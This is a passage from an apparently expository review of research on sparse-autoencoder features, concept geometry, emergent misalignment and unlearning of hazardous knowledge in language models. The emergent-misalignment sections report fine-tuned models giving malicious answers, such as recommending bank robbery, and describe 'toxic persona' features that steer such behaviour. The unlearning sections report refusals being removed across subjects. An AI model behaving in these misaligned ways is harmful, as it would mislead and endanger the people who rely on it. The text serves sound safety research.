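A 2017 method called network dissection is more systematic. People outline concepts in photographs, and researchers score how well a unit's activation matches an outline by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. A perfect match scores 1, but the study counted any score of at least 0.04 as a match. Two patches of 100 pixels each reach that score if they share only 8 pixels, since 8/192 is about 0.04. Even the best examples scored no more than 0.3. In the network with the clearest results,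 up to 37 units matched "airplane", and only about a quarter of the concepts matched any unit.

These scores measure only coactivation. A follow-up study tested the units' functional role by removing individual units, which lowered performance on a class by about 8% on average and by 50% in one extreme case. Freiesleben infers that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm to the recognition of airplanes. That doesn't follow, because the remaining units may be able to make up for one missing unit but not for all 37. His case is strong against single units but weaker against small groups.

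### How researchers find and name features

Superposition would explain why one unit responds to cats, cars and bees. To separate what the units mix, researchers use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the activations as a sum of feature directions. The first part of an autoencoder, the encoder, computes the features' strengths f from the activations a:

f = ReLU(W_enc a + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The second part, the decoder, holds the directions and adds them up at these strengths to give the reconstruction â. A common training loss is

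loss = ‖a − â‖² + λ · (sum of the strengths)

The second term penalises using many features at once. Researchers choose λ and the size of the dictionary, but they don't specify which topics the autoencoder should find.

Researchers name a feature after finding it, usually from the texts that activate it most strongly. They may also ask a language model for a description, check which vocabulary tokens match the feature's direction, or add the direction to the activations and see how the output changes. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) warns that the texts with the strongest activations can be misleading.

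Suppose a feature is active on 1,000 passages in a sample, and the 20 strongest are all about influenza. If the other 980 are about fevers of every kind, the name "influenza" is too narrow. The top 20 also omit any influenza passages on which the feature is inactive. Precision is the share of active cases that fit the name, and recall is the share of fitting cases on which the feature is active. The strongest examples give a rough estimate of precision, which is probably too high, and no estimate of recall.

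Some features and units cover more than one human topic. In 2021, Goh and colleagues at OpenAI found a neuron in the image model CLIP that responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and drawings of Spider-Man. Deleting it to remove the comic-book character would also affect how CLIP handles spiders. In 2024, Anthropic reported a feature in its model Claude 3 Sonnet that was active on both backdoors in computer code and pictures of hidden cameras, which a document classifier would put under separate topics.

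Features can also be narrower than a topic. When researchers enlarge the dictionary, a feature for mathematics may split into features for algebra, geometry and so on. They call this feature splitting. The new features need not match divisions that people would choose. In one autoencoder, Chanin and colleagues found one feature for tokens that start with a capital L and another for tokens that start with a small l. They also cite work in which an autoencoder trained on another autoencoder's decoder broke an "Einstein" feature into parts that included "German", "physicist" and "starts with E".

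### A feature for S that misses some S words

To measure precision and recall, researchers need a property with an exact definition, so Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a word. They gave Google's Gemma 2 2B single-token words and had it name each word's first letter. They trained a linear classifier for each letter on the model's activations, then looked for the autoencoder feature that best matched each classifier. No autoencoder in Google DeepMind's public collection for this model did as well as the classifiers.

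One feature in layer 3 seemed to mean "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", although the model could spell the word. A feature for the word "short" activated instead. Its direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the classifier's S direction, about a fifth of the first feature's cosine, but it activated about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the S direction as the first feature usually did.

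Removing the "short" feature affected the model's spelling of the word far more than removing any other feature. When the researchers first took the S direction out of that feature, removing what remained of it had no significant effect. They call this effect "feature absorption" because the specific feature has absorbed the general one. It happens in the autoencoder and doesn't change the model, unlike routing absorption, which affects where a model stores knowledge during training.

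The penalty on active features explains why this happens. Suppose that "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles. With a separate feature for each, the word "short" needs both at strength 1, and the penalty is 2. The autoencoder can instead learn a single feature for "short" that points halfway between them. At strength √2, this feature produces the same sum, and the penalty falls to about 1.41. The general "starts with S" feature must then be inactive on "short", or the reconstruction would contain too much of the S direction.

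Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature occurred only with another, just as the word "short" always starts with S, the specific feature absorbed the general one. The autoencoder still recovered the two unrelated features.

Absorption appeared in every autoencoder tested, including hundreds of public ones, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes only cases where one feature clearly outweighs all the others. *Tree SAE* (2026), whose method is designed to learn hierarchies of features, still uses the same letter task to measure both splitting and absorption.

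Subjects also form hierarchies, so something similar could well happen to them. If a "virus" feature does not activate on influenza because an influenza feature activates instead, clamping the "virus" feature would leave much of the model's representation of influenza intact.

### Does the gap belong to the model or the tool?

The gap in the S feature comes from the autoencoder. The linear classifier found one direction that also worked for "short", and the removal experiment indicated that the model used that direction. In the artificial test, where the researchers built the true features themselves, the gap appeared only in the autoencoder's version of them.

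Splitting also depends at least partly on the tool, since the same model yields broader or narrower features when the dictionary's size changes. So a developer can't tell how many separate parts biology has in a model by counting biology features.

The linear classifier has the opposite bias. People choose its labels, so it tends to find a human category wherever the activations contain enough information to recover one, whether or not the model uses it. Better evidence comes from changing a direction and seeing a predictable change in behaviour on texts that weren't used to choose that direction. This is close to Freiesleben's second condition. Directions for first letters pass such a test, but virology has no exact definition, so it would be much harder to say when a feature's failure to activate is an error.

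### The geometry of a hierarchy

If the tool used to find features handles hierarchies badly, researchers can instead start with a known hierarchy and look for it in the model. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) does this with WordNet, a database that arranges words into categories and subcategories. The paper uses the model's output layer, which has one vector for every token in the vocabulary and uses these vectors to score possible next tokens.

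They first rescale these vectors so that they are centred on zero and vary equally in all directions. Each category then gets a vector of its own. If a is the vector for "animal" and g is the vector of an animal word such as "tiger", the theory predicts

a·g / ‖a‖² = 1

for every animal word, and 0 for other words. A set of categories, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, forms the corners of a solid shape, in this case a tetrahedron.

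When one concept is a kind of another, the hierarchy appears as a right angle between vectors. In a talk on the work, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) use the example of "animal", whose vector is at right angles to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". If a is the vector for "animal", the vector for "mammal" is a + m, where m is what sets mammals apart, and the vector for "bird" is a + b, where b is what sets birds apart. The first version of the paper tested this geometry on 957 concepts in Google's Gemma, and the published version (2025) added LLaMA-3.

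The geometry affects removal. Suppose a, m and b have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. The table shows what would remain of each category's vector after projecting out a direction.

| Direction removed | Left of "animal" | Left of "mammal" | Left of "bird" |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, what animals share | 0 | m | b |
| m, what sets mammals apart | a | a | a + b |
| a + m, the whole mammal vector | ½a − ½m | 0 | ½a − ½m + b |

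Removing the parent category leaves the children distinguishable, much as image models still drew cars after the removal of "vehicle", although those methods worked differently. Removing a child category can damage its siblings, depending on which direction the developer removes. For example, removing the whole mammal vector also removes half of the "animal" part from birds. A developer who wants to remove virology would therefore do better to find its direction by comparing virology with the rest of biology than with text in general. This follows from the geometry, but an experiment could still contradict it.

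The account covers a small part of a model. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that the method works only for single-token concepts, so it can't place Babe Ruth among baseball players. The output layer determines which word comes next, while most of what the model knows about mammals lies in earlier layers.

Critics question whether the right angles mean anything. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that both the right angles and the solid shapes arise trivially in spaces with so many dimensions. Right angles can also arise because every mammal is an animal, so words for mammals help to estimate both the "mammal" and "animal" vectors. Park replied by estimating the vectors from separate sets of words. The right angles remained with the model's real vectors but disappeared with shuffled ones. This answers the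 objection about right angles well, but it doesn't address the solid shapes.

Another explanation is that the geometry reflects which words people use together. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Representations Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, a 2026 paper, notes that words close together in WordNet occur together more often. It proves that under certain conditions, the main directions in simple word vectors separate the broad branches first and then the finer ones, and it finds the same pattern in Gemma 2B. If this explanation is right, a model's hierarchy will match a human one only as far as people's word use does. Word use matches the human hierarchy well for animals, but it may not for a category such as dangerous biology.

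### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning studies provide the clearest evidence that a network's internal divisions do not always follow topics. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that most of the broad effect disappeared when the same code was presented as material for a security course. The topic was the same in both versions, so it cannot explain the difference. The most likely cause is the intent that the answers implied.

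*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) extended the effect to eight more subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each subject, the researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers, then tested it on 44 prompts about other things. Wrong answers in any subject made the model broadly misaligned, and correct answers did not. One model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly.

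To find out what had changed in the misaligned models, researchers trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer. They took the 1,000 features whose activity on the test prompts had increased most, strengthened each in turn in the original model, and kept the ten that made it most misaligned without making it incoherent. By the researchers' descriptions, none of the ten is about code, cars or medicine. The feature with the strongest effect, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, is most active on speech by morally questionable characters and on prompts that ask a model to play one. Several others concern sarcasm. Weakening the toxic persona feature made misaligned models behave better, and its activity separated all the misaligned models from the aligned ones.

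Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters during its original training. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, because that lowers the loss, and the model also takes on their other habits.

The names of these features can mislead, as other features' names can. Two of the ten are called "misc. fiction/narration" and "first person narrative", and neither label suggests that the feature can make a model malicious. The study also found no single feature that controls all bad behaviour. The toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more false answers, while one of the sarcasm features could cause false answers.

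A retraining experiment suggests that broad misalignment is partly separate from the tendency to write insecure code. Researchers took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on correct health advice. After 35 steps, 0.5% of its answers were misaligned. But at the end of retraining, it was still more likely to write insecure code than a model retrained on secure code.

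Later studies found similar features in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) steered single features in four models with public weights and produced misalignment rates of up to 62%. Among a million web documents, those that best matched the features were stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* studied a few directions already present in Qwen2.5-14B before fine-tuning. Blocking them throughout fine-tuning reduced misalignment from 27.7% to 0.0%, and adding them to the original model raised it to as much as 45.4%. This is strong causal evidence, but it comes from one model.

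*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) varied the subject and the kind of task separately. On tutoring prompts across subjects, models trained on bad tutoring were much more misaligned than models trained on bad critiques. Misalignment differed more between kinds of task than between subjects, so a developer who sorted the training data by subject would miss the more important division.

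The breadth of the effect also depends on the training method, so the same data can produce a broad change or a mostly narrow one. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), researchers trained a model with 32 billion weights on insecure code. When they updated all the weights instead of adding a small low-rank adapter, broad misalignment stayed at or below 1.8%, even on prompts that forced the model to answer in prose.

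### Similarity to the training data as a rival explanation

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) dispute the persona account in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They argue that a model becomes misaligned mainly on prompts whose activations resemble those of its fine-tuning data. They tested 12 combinations of six models and four harmful datasets. For each of 822 prompts, they measured how far the prompt's activations in the original model were from the average for the fine-tuning prompts. The further away a prompt was, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answer, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. For the original models' answers, the correlation was only −0.07.

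These figures probably make the relationship look tighter than it is. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts before computing the correlations, which removes much of the variation between prompts. They also report the layer with the best result for each combination, but the pattern does hold across many layers. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also finds that a model's activations before fine-tuning predict which prompts it will later answer badly.

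The distance evidently depends a great deal on the format of the data, as well as its topic. When Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, or insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by 52.5% on average.

The training data also affects which internal directions carry the misalignment. In Olmo-3.1-32B, the directions from models trained on bad medical and bad financial advice had an average cosine similarity of 0.77, but the directions from the medical-advice and insecure-code models were almost at right angles (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised it to 15.3%. This is good evidence against one direction for all bad behaviour.

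The evidence against personas is weaker. Li and colleagues told original models to act evil and found an average correlation of only −0.08 between distance and harm, compared with −0.75 after fine-tuning. They conclude that fine-tuning differs from adopting a persona. But the correlations for the evil prompt ranged from −0.66 to +0.69 across four models. In Olmo, the two methods looked alike, with correlations of −0.66 for the evil prompt and −0.65 after fine-tuning.

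Both accounts could be partly right, since fine-tuning may strengthen a persona feature most on prompts that resemble the data. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) mentions a third proposal, that a broad change is easier for the optimizer to learn than a narrow one. Under all three accounts, a change made with data on one subject can affect other subjects.

### Unlearning refusals in one subject

Removal can spread in the same way. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, used NPO to make two models stop refusing requests in a single area, either cybersecurity or safety. They used each model's own refusals in that area as the forget set, so they didn't have to train on harmful answers. The table gives the percentage of test prompts each model refused.

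| Model | Refusals removed | Cybersecurity | Safety | Bias | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 67.0 | 94.0 | 96.5 | 100 |
| Mistral 7B | Cybersecurity | 6.0 | 64.0 | 94.5 | 99.0 |
| Mistral 7B | Safety | 10.0 | 36.6 | 39.5 | 96.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 93.0 | 98.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Cybersecurity | 10.0 | 91.0 | 94.5 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Safety | 13.0 | 18.3 | 62.0 | 71.0 |

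Removing refusals about cybersecurity mostly affected that category alone, although Mistral's refusal rate for safety also fell by 30 points. Removing refusals about safety reduced refusals in almost every category. In both models, the refusal rate for cybersecurity ended up lower than the rate for safety, which was the target. MMLU scores again barely changed, falling by no more than about a point.

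One explanation is that the models use a common mechanism for refusing, whatever the subject. Mushtaq and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which a single direction controlled refusals across many subjects. Removing safety refusals also cut Qwen's wrongful refusals of harmless prompts from 51.5% to 10.5%, which fits this explanation. Another explanation is that "safety" is a vague category whose prompts overlap with those in other categories. In Mistral's fifth layer, the safety direction was similar to the activations for all the other areas, while the cybersecurity direction was similar mainly to those for safety. This matches how the damage spread, but two removals are too few to establish a link.

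The study removed a behaviour rather than knowledge, and a model that refuses less isn't necessarily malicious, so "emergent misalignment" is a loose description of the result. The study gives no direct evidence that removing knowledge of virology would change how a model behaves on other subjects, but it does show that a forget set drawn from one subject can alter a behaviour that many subjects share.

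Adding refusals from the other areas as a retain set repaired part of the damage. After safety refusals were removed from Mistral, the refusal rate for cybersecurity returned to 69.5%, slightly above its original level, but the rate for bias recovered only to 56.5%, compared with 96.5% originally.

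## Methods that try to fit the removal to the intended category

Some networks have features that respond to intent rather than topic, which matters when the harmful and useful parts of a subject share most of their content. Work on vaccines and on biological weapons depends on knowing how a virus enters cells, how it spreads and how the immune system recognises it. The line between them depends on what someone wants to do with that knowledge, and that purpose can be part of a request but not of the facts about a virus.

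Suppose a model stores 100 facts that would help a weapon-maker, and 90 of them also help vaccine researchers. If the developer removes all 100, the researchers lose 90 useful facts. If the developer removes only the ten that don't help researchers, the weapon-maker still has 90, though the missing ten may be the most important. The developer could instead suppress the facts by leaving them in the model and making its answers depend on the apparent purpose of each request, but this fails if the person asking lies convincingly.

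A network could store the ten purely harmful facts in their own part of the weights, as it could any group of facts. For the shared facts, it could separate harmful uses from harmless ones only by representing what a request seems to be for. Models probably have something like this representation, since chat models refuse many harmful requests and answer harmless ones on the same subject. But it affects when a model uses a fact, and deleting it would not remove the fact itself.

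### Pairs that differ in intent

Kale and Harris (2026), in *ConceptGuard*, built a benchmark for the boundary between harmful and benign examples of the same concept. It has 2,583 pairs covering 68 concepts, such as cybersecurity, social engineering and disinformation. In one pair, the harmful request is for a script that steals user data, and the benign one asks how to protect user data on a network. The harmful answers came from GPT-3.5. For each one, GPT-5 then wrote a benign question and answer on the same concept, with a similar length and structure.

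Kale and Harris trained each model on both halves of the pairs and then tried to remove the harmful half, using the benign half as the retain set. Another model, GPT-5.4, graded the answers from 0 to 1, for harmfulness on harmful requests and for helpfulness on benign ones. The main score is

separation = average helpfulness − average harmfulness

A perfect model would score 1. A model that answers every request well and one that writes only gibberish both score about 0, so the score's two parts are needed to tell them apart. The table gives all three numbers for Llama-3.1-8B but only the separation for Qwen2.5-3B. SimNPO is a version of NPO that makes no comparison with the original model.

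| Training | Harmfulness, Llama | Helpfulness, Llama | Separation, Llama | Separation, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.08 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Both halves | 0.65 | 0.59 | −0.06 | −0.13 |
| Both, then gradient ascent | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Both, then UNDIAL | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.24 | 0.02 |
| Both, then SimNPO | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Both, then RMU | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
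| Benign half only | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

The last row shows the retrained model, which a perfect removal would match, and no method came close. Gradient ascent removed the harmful answers but left Llama less helpful than before any training. RMU kept most of the helpfulness, but the resulting model's answers to harmful requests were still more than twice as harmful as the original model's. On Qwen, RMU's separation rose to 0.53 at 32 billion weights, but the original model's separation also rose with size, from 0.22 to 0.38.

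How well a concept separated depended more on the model than on the method. Automation was among the three best-separated concepts for three of the four methods on Qwen2.5-3B, but among the three worst for all four on Llama.

The benchmark tests an easier kind of overlap than the one in virology, because its benign and harmful halves share a subject and much of their wording, but not necessarily much expertise. The model trained only on the benign half gave the most helpful answers, so training on the harmful half wasn't necessary for them. A person can explain how to protect data without knowing how to write a program that steals it. Kale and Harris also left out concepts such as bioterrorism, where even asking for information may be risky.

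Even so, existing methods might score higher if their settings were tuned, which the researchers didn't do. But some features of the benchmark make the task easier. GPT-3.5 and GPT-5 write differently, so a method could learn to distinguish the two authors instead of the two intentions. The test questions also came from the training answers, so the scores partly measure memorisation. The pairs represent the developer's boundary, but two language models wrote nearly all of their text.

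### Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning

A retain set penalises damage to harmless answers after a weight change has caused it. A method from October 2026, Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning (OBU), tries to rule out such changes in advance. Ronchetti (2026), in *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models*, starts by running 2,076 of ConceptGuard's benign questions through the model. In each of the last quarter of the layers, he records the activations h that enter one weight matrix W, which carries the output of the attention heads back into the rest of the network. He then averages over all the tokens:

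K = average of h·hᵀ

The eigenvectors of K are the main directions of these activations, and each eigenvalue is the average squared length along its direction. OBU keeps the leading directions that together account for 95% of the total. If the columns of V are these directions, the matrix

P = I − V·Vᵀ

removes everything that lies along them. OBU multiplies every change to the weights by P:

new weights = W + ΔW·P

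If an activation h lies entirely within the protected directions, then P·h = 0 and the layer's output stays at W·h for any ΔW. The change to the layer's weights is therefore orthogonal to the benign activations.

The main version, Projected LoRA, finds ΔW by training a low-rank adapter with gradient ascent on a capped loss, using 800 passages from WMDP's cybersecurity forget set. A second version, which needs no training, finds the main directions of the activations on the hazardous passages, builds a matrix F that projects onto them, and subtracts W·F·P from the weights.

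Suppose benign questions produce activations along a direction b, and a hazardous passage produces 0.8b + 0.6c, where c is perpendicular to b. The change to W can act only on the 0.6c. If another hazardous passage produces activations entirely along b, no permitted change to W can affect it. OBU therefore protects whatever the two kinds of text share, so it can remove less when they share more. In the virology example, it would at best act on the ten facts that only the weapon-maker needs.

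Despite its name, the method estimates only the benign side of the boundary. Ronchetti acknowledges that "boundary" describes how people constructed the prompts, and he didn't measure a margin between the two kinds of activation. He chose the last layers because he assumed they distinguish intent best, but he didn't test this. In those layers, 100 benign questions took up only 8% of the dimensions. This left most of them free for the removal, though free dimensions help only if hazardous text uses them. The 2,076 questions in the main experiment probably took up more than 8%, because elsewhere in the network, going from 100 to 500 questions raised the protected share from 16.0% to 26.6%.

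The table shows the results of Projected LoRA. The first results column gives the share of 519 hazardous ConceptGuard requests that the model answered instead of refusing.

| Model | Hazardous requests answered | WMDP cybersecurity accuracy | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.5% → 3.9% | 49.3% → 48.0% | 73.9% → 72.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 30.6% → 23.3% | 41.1% → 40.6% | 57.1% → 56.3% |
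| Granite-4.2-3B | 78.0% → 66.9% | 38.4% → 28.1% | 52.4% → 32.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 98.8% → 99.6% | 42.7% → 42.1% | 58.0% → 58.2% |

After the training, Qwen refused many more hazardous requests but could still answer almost as many cybersecurity questions. Only Granite lost much of its hazardous knowledge, and it lost even more general knowledge. Ronchetti concludes that the method mainly steers models towards refusals and doesn't erase the facts. The training contained no refusals, so it probably made technical answers less likely, which left refusals the model had already learned as the most likely reply. SmolLM3 hardly ever refused before the training and didn't start refusing after it.

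The evidence that OBU protects benign neighbours is weak. All four models still answered at least 99.6% of the benign questions, but any response that wasn't a refusal counted as an answer, even if it was wrong. Granite answered 99.8% of them after losing 20 points on MMLU, so a high answer rate doesn't rule out serious damage.

Ronchetti compared OBU only with the same training without the projection, on Qwen, and not with RMU, NPO or LEACE. The unprojected version also left the rate of benign answers unchanged. It answered 4.2% of direct hazardous requests, and OBU answered 1.5%. When one harmless question and answer came before the request, the unprojected version answered none and OBU answered 15.8%. Ronchetti suggests that training without the projection had damaged the model's ability to process the harmless example, but he reports no test of this.

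OBU's WMDP score didn't rise during 100 steps of retraining, but this is weak evidence that OBU resists relearning. The score had fallen by only about 1.2 points, or some 23 of 1,987 questions, so there was very little to recover.

The data determine which directions OBU protects, but the line between the requests the model refuses and those it answers seems to come mostly from its earlier safety training.

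### Adding near neighbours to the retain set

A developer can also protect related knowledge by adding examples of it to the retain set. These examples distinguish the target from other properties of the forget texts. If every text containing "Challenger" is about the 1986 space shuttle disaster, the word identifies the target as well as the event does.

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026) observed this error in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*. After removing the Challenger disaster with a simple retain set, they asked the models for the first letter to appear twice in the word "Challenger". The original model correctly answered L, but the models treated with five existing methods gave wrong answers or gibberish. RMU disrupted the model whenever the word was capitalized and had no effect otherwise.

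Their dataset, SUITE, defines the boundary in much more detail. Its four targets are the Challenger disaster, the Salem witch trials, Steve Jobs's medical history and Britney Spears's conservatorship. Each has 25 facts to remove and 16 tiers of related questions that the model should still be able to answer. For the Challenger disaster, tier 0 includes the year of the shuttle's first flight, nearby tiers cover topics such as the Columbia disaster, and later ones cover other accidents and space missions. Other questions share only a word with the target, such as the depth of the ocean trench Challenger Deep, or only a sentence pattern, such as how many seconds Usain Bolt took to run 100 metres.

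Training on SUITE instead of the simpler set helped most methods. For gradient difference, the share of disaster facts the model still revealed fell from 16% to 4%, and accuracy on the retain questions rose from 23.8% to 45.2%, compared with 51.1% in the original model. For NPO, the share of facts revealed fell from 96% to 12%, but accuracy on the retain questions also fell slightly, from 40.8% to 39.8%. After RMU, the model still revealed nearly every fact when questions gave the answer and asked for the event. SUITE also adds such reversed questions to the forget set, so the improvement can't be attributed to the neighbours alone.

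The next table shows what happened when Peleg and colleagues removed all four targets in turn from Llama-3.2-3B. JensUn and the team's new method, JensUn++, train the model to refuse questions about the target. The last three columns give accuracy on questions that weren't used during the removal.

| Method | Target facts revealed | Tier 0 | Tiers 1–10 | Tiers 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 44.0% | 42.5% | 57.2% |
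| Gradient difference | 38% | 17.3% | 37.2% | 47.0% |
| NPO | 29% | 24.0% | 30.9% | 45.4% |
| JensUn | 14% | 25.3% | 38.2% | 53.0% |
| JensUn++ | 3% | 38.7% | 40.1% | 54.6% |

Half of the tier 0 questions were in the retain set, but accuracy on the other half still fell sharply with most methods. Accuracy held up better on tiers 11 to 15, although the retain set contained no questions from them. Including near neighbours in the retain set therefore protects the facts they state and some facts around them, but the knowledge closest to the target is still the most likely to be damaged. Ko and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to repair knowledge holes. Predicting the damage before unlearning could help a developer choose which neighbours to add first.

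The closer a neighbour is to the target, the more training on its examples weakens the removal. In the earlier example, where the gradients had a cosine of 0.5, training on the neighbour halved the rise in the target's loss. With a cosine of 0.9, it would cut the rise by nine-tenths. More training steps can still separate the target from the neighbour, but if the harmful and useful texts state the same fact, training on one cancels training on the other.

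A neighbouring fact can also reveal the target. If the retain set includes the fact that Challenger never flew after January 1986, that is strong evidence about what happened to the shuttle.

These methods follow the developer's boundary where there are examples, but elsewhere the boundary depends on what the model treats as similar. Choosing the examples also requires some measure of how close topics are. In SUITE, Gemini 3 Pro generated the tiers and people corrected them, so the ranking may not match how close the topics are inside the treated model. Peleg and colleagues suggest using the treated model itself to find a concept's neighbours.

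### Letting the model write the forget set

The model being edited can also help define what to remove. ELM uses the model to classify existing texts, whereas *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (Yamashita, Yamanaka and colleagues, 2025) uses it to write the texts. The paper represents the model's knowledge as triplets of subject, relation and object. These form a graph in which people, places and events are nodes and relations are edges. The paper defines a concept as one node plus every edge that touches it.

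In a small graph with Harry Potter as the target, the definition and the method would treat the edges as follows.

| Edge | Under the definition | In the forget set? |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter – studied at – Hogwarts | Goes | Yes |
| Harry Potter – defeated – Voldemort | Goes | Yes |
| J.K. Rowling – created – Harry Potter | Goes | Only if the model also states it with Harry Potter first |
| Hermione Granger – studied at – Hogwarts | Stays | No |
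| Albus Dumbledore – headmaster of – Hogwarts | Stays | No |

Only the Harry Potter node is removed. The nodes for Hogwarts, Voldemort, Rowling, Hermione and Dumbledore stay, and the model should still know where Hermione went to school. The third edge is a problem because the method requires every triplet to begin with the target's name.

The method prompts the model for triplets about the target and uses the original model to check whether each one is true. It turns each accepted triplet into ten sentences and applies gradient ascent or NPO to the words after the target's name. This lowers the probability of "defeated Voldemort" after "Harry Potter" without directly training on the name. The method prompts for new triplets in every round, so the forget set reflects what the model can still generate. In alternate steps, it also trains on longer descriptions of the target that the original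 model generated at the start.

Yamashita and colleagues removed knowledge of 30 real people, one person at a time. They tested whether the model could fill in the person's name in a Wikipedia article and supply facts about the person, such as a birthplace. They used only questions that the original model had answered correctly, so the original model scores 100% by definition. The table gives the results for Mistral-7B with gradient ascent.

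| Forget set | Target's name | Target's facts | Other people's names | Other people's facts | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 62.2% |
| Wikipedia article | 0% | 0% | 9.3% | 12.4% | 45.0% |
| Written by the model | 0% | 0% | 69.8% | 84.0% | 59.1% |
| Written by the model, with a list of relations | 0% | 0% | 74.2% | 89.1% | 60.6% |

The statements the model generated were a much better forget set than the encyclopedia article. An article mentions many other people and places, and the model may never have learned some of its contents. But the removal still erased about 30% of the other names the model had learned, and about half of them on Llama-3.1-8B. These other names were chosen at random, so the test doesn't show how the removal would affect the names of a target's relatives or colleagues.

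The forget set also didn't determine exactly which facts were removed. Without the list of relations, Mistral lost every fact it had known about the targets, although the triplets covered only 38% of them. The longer descriptions may have contained some of the others, but the removal probably also spread to facts that none of the texts stated. With the list, the triplets covered 88% of the facts, and the model's knowledge of other people was damaged less. A more complete description of the target apparently gives more control over what is removed.

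The graph reflects what the model has learned about the target, including its mistakes. GPT-4 judged about 31% of Mistral's triplets false, although the original model had accepted them. For Jesus Christ, the first triplets covered central facts such as Bethlehem and the Sermon on the Mount. Later ones included the number of languages the Bible has been translated into, which has little to do with him. Yamashita and colleagues suggest stopping when the triplets become peripheral, but someone still has to decide what counts as peripheral. Clustered gradient routing has a similar weakness.

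The method suits people and events much better than subjects. Most facts in virology connect a particular virus to a protein, a cell or a disease without mentioning the word "virology", so a graph centred on the subject's name would miss nearly all of them. Weapon-making also depends on procedures, which Yamashita and colleagues leave for future work. And an edge between a virus and the cells it infects would look the same to a vaccine researcher and a weapon-maker.
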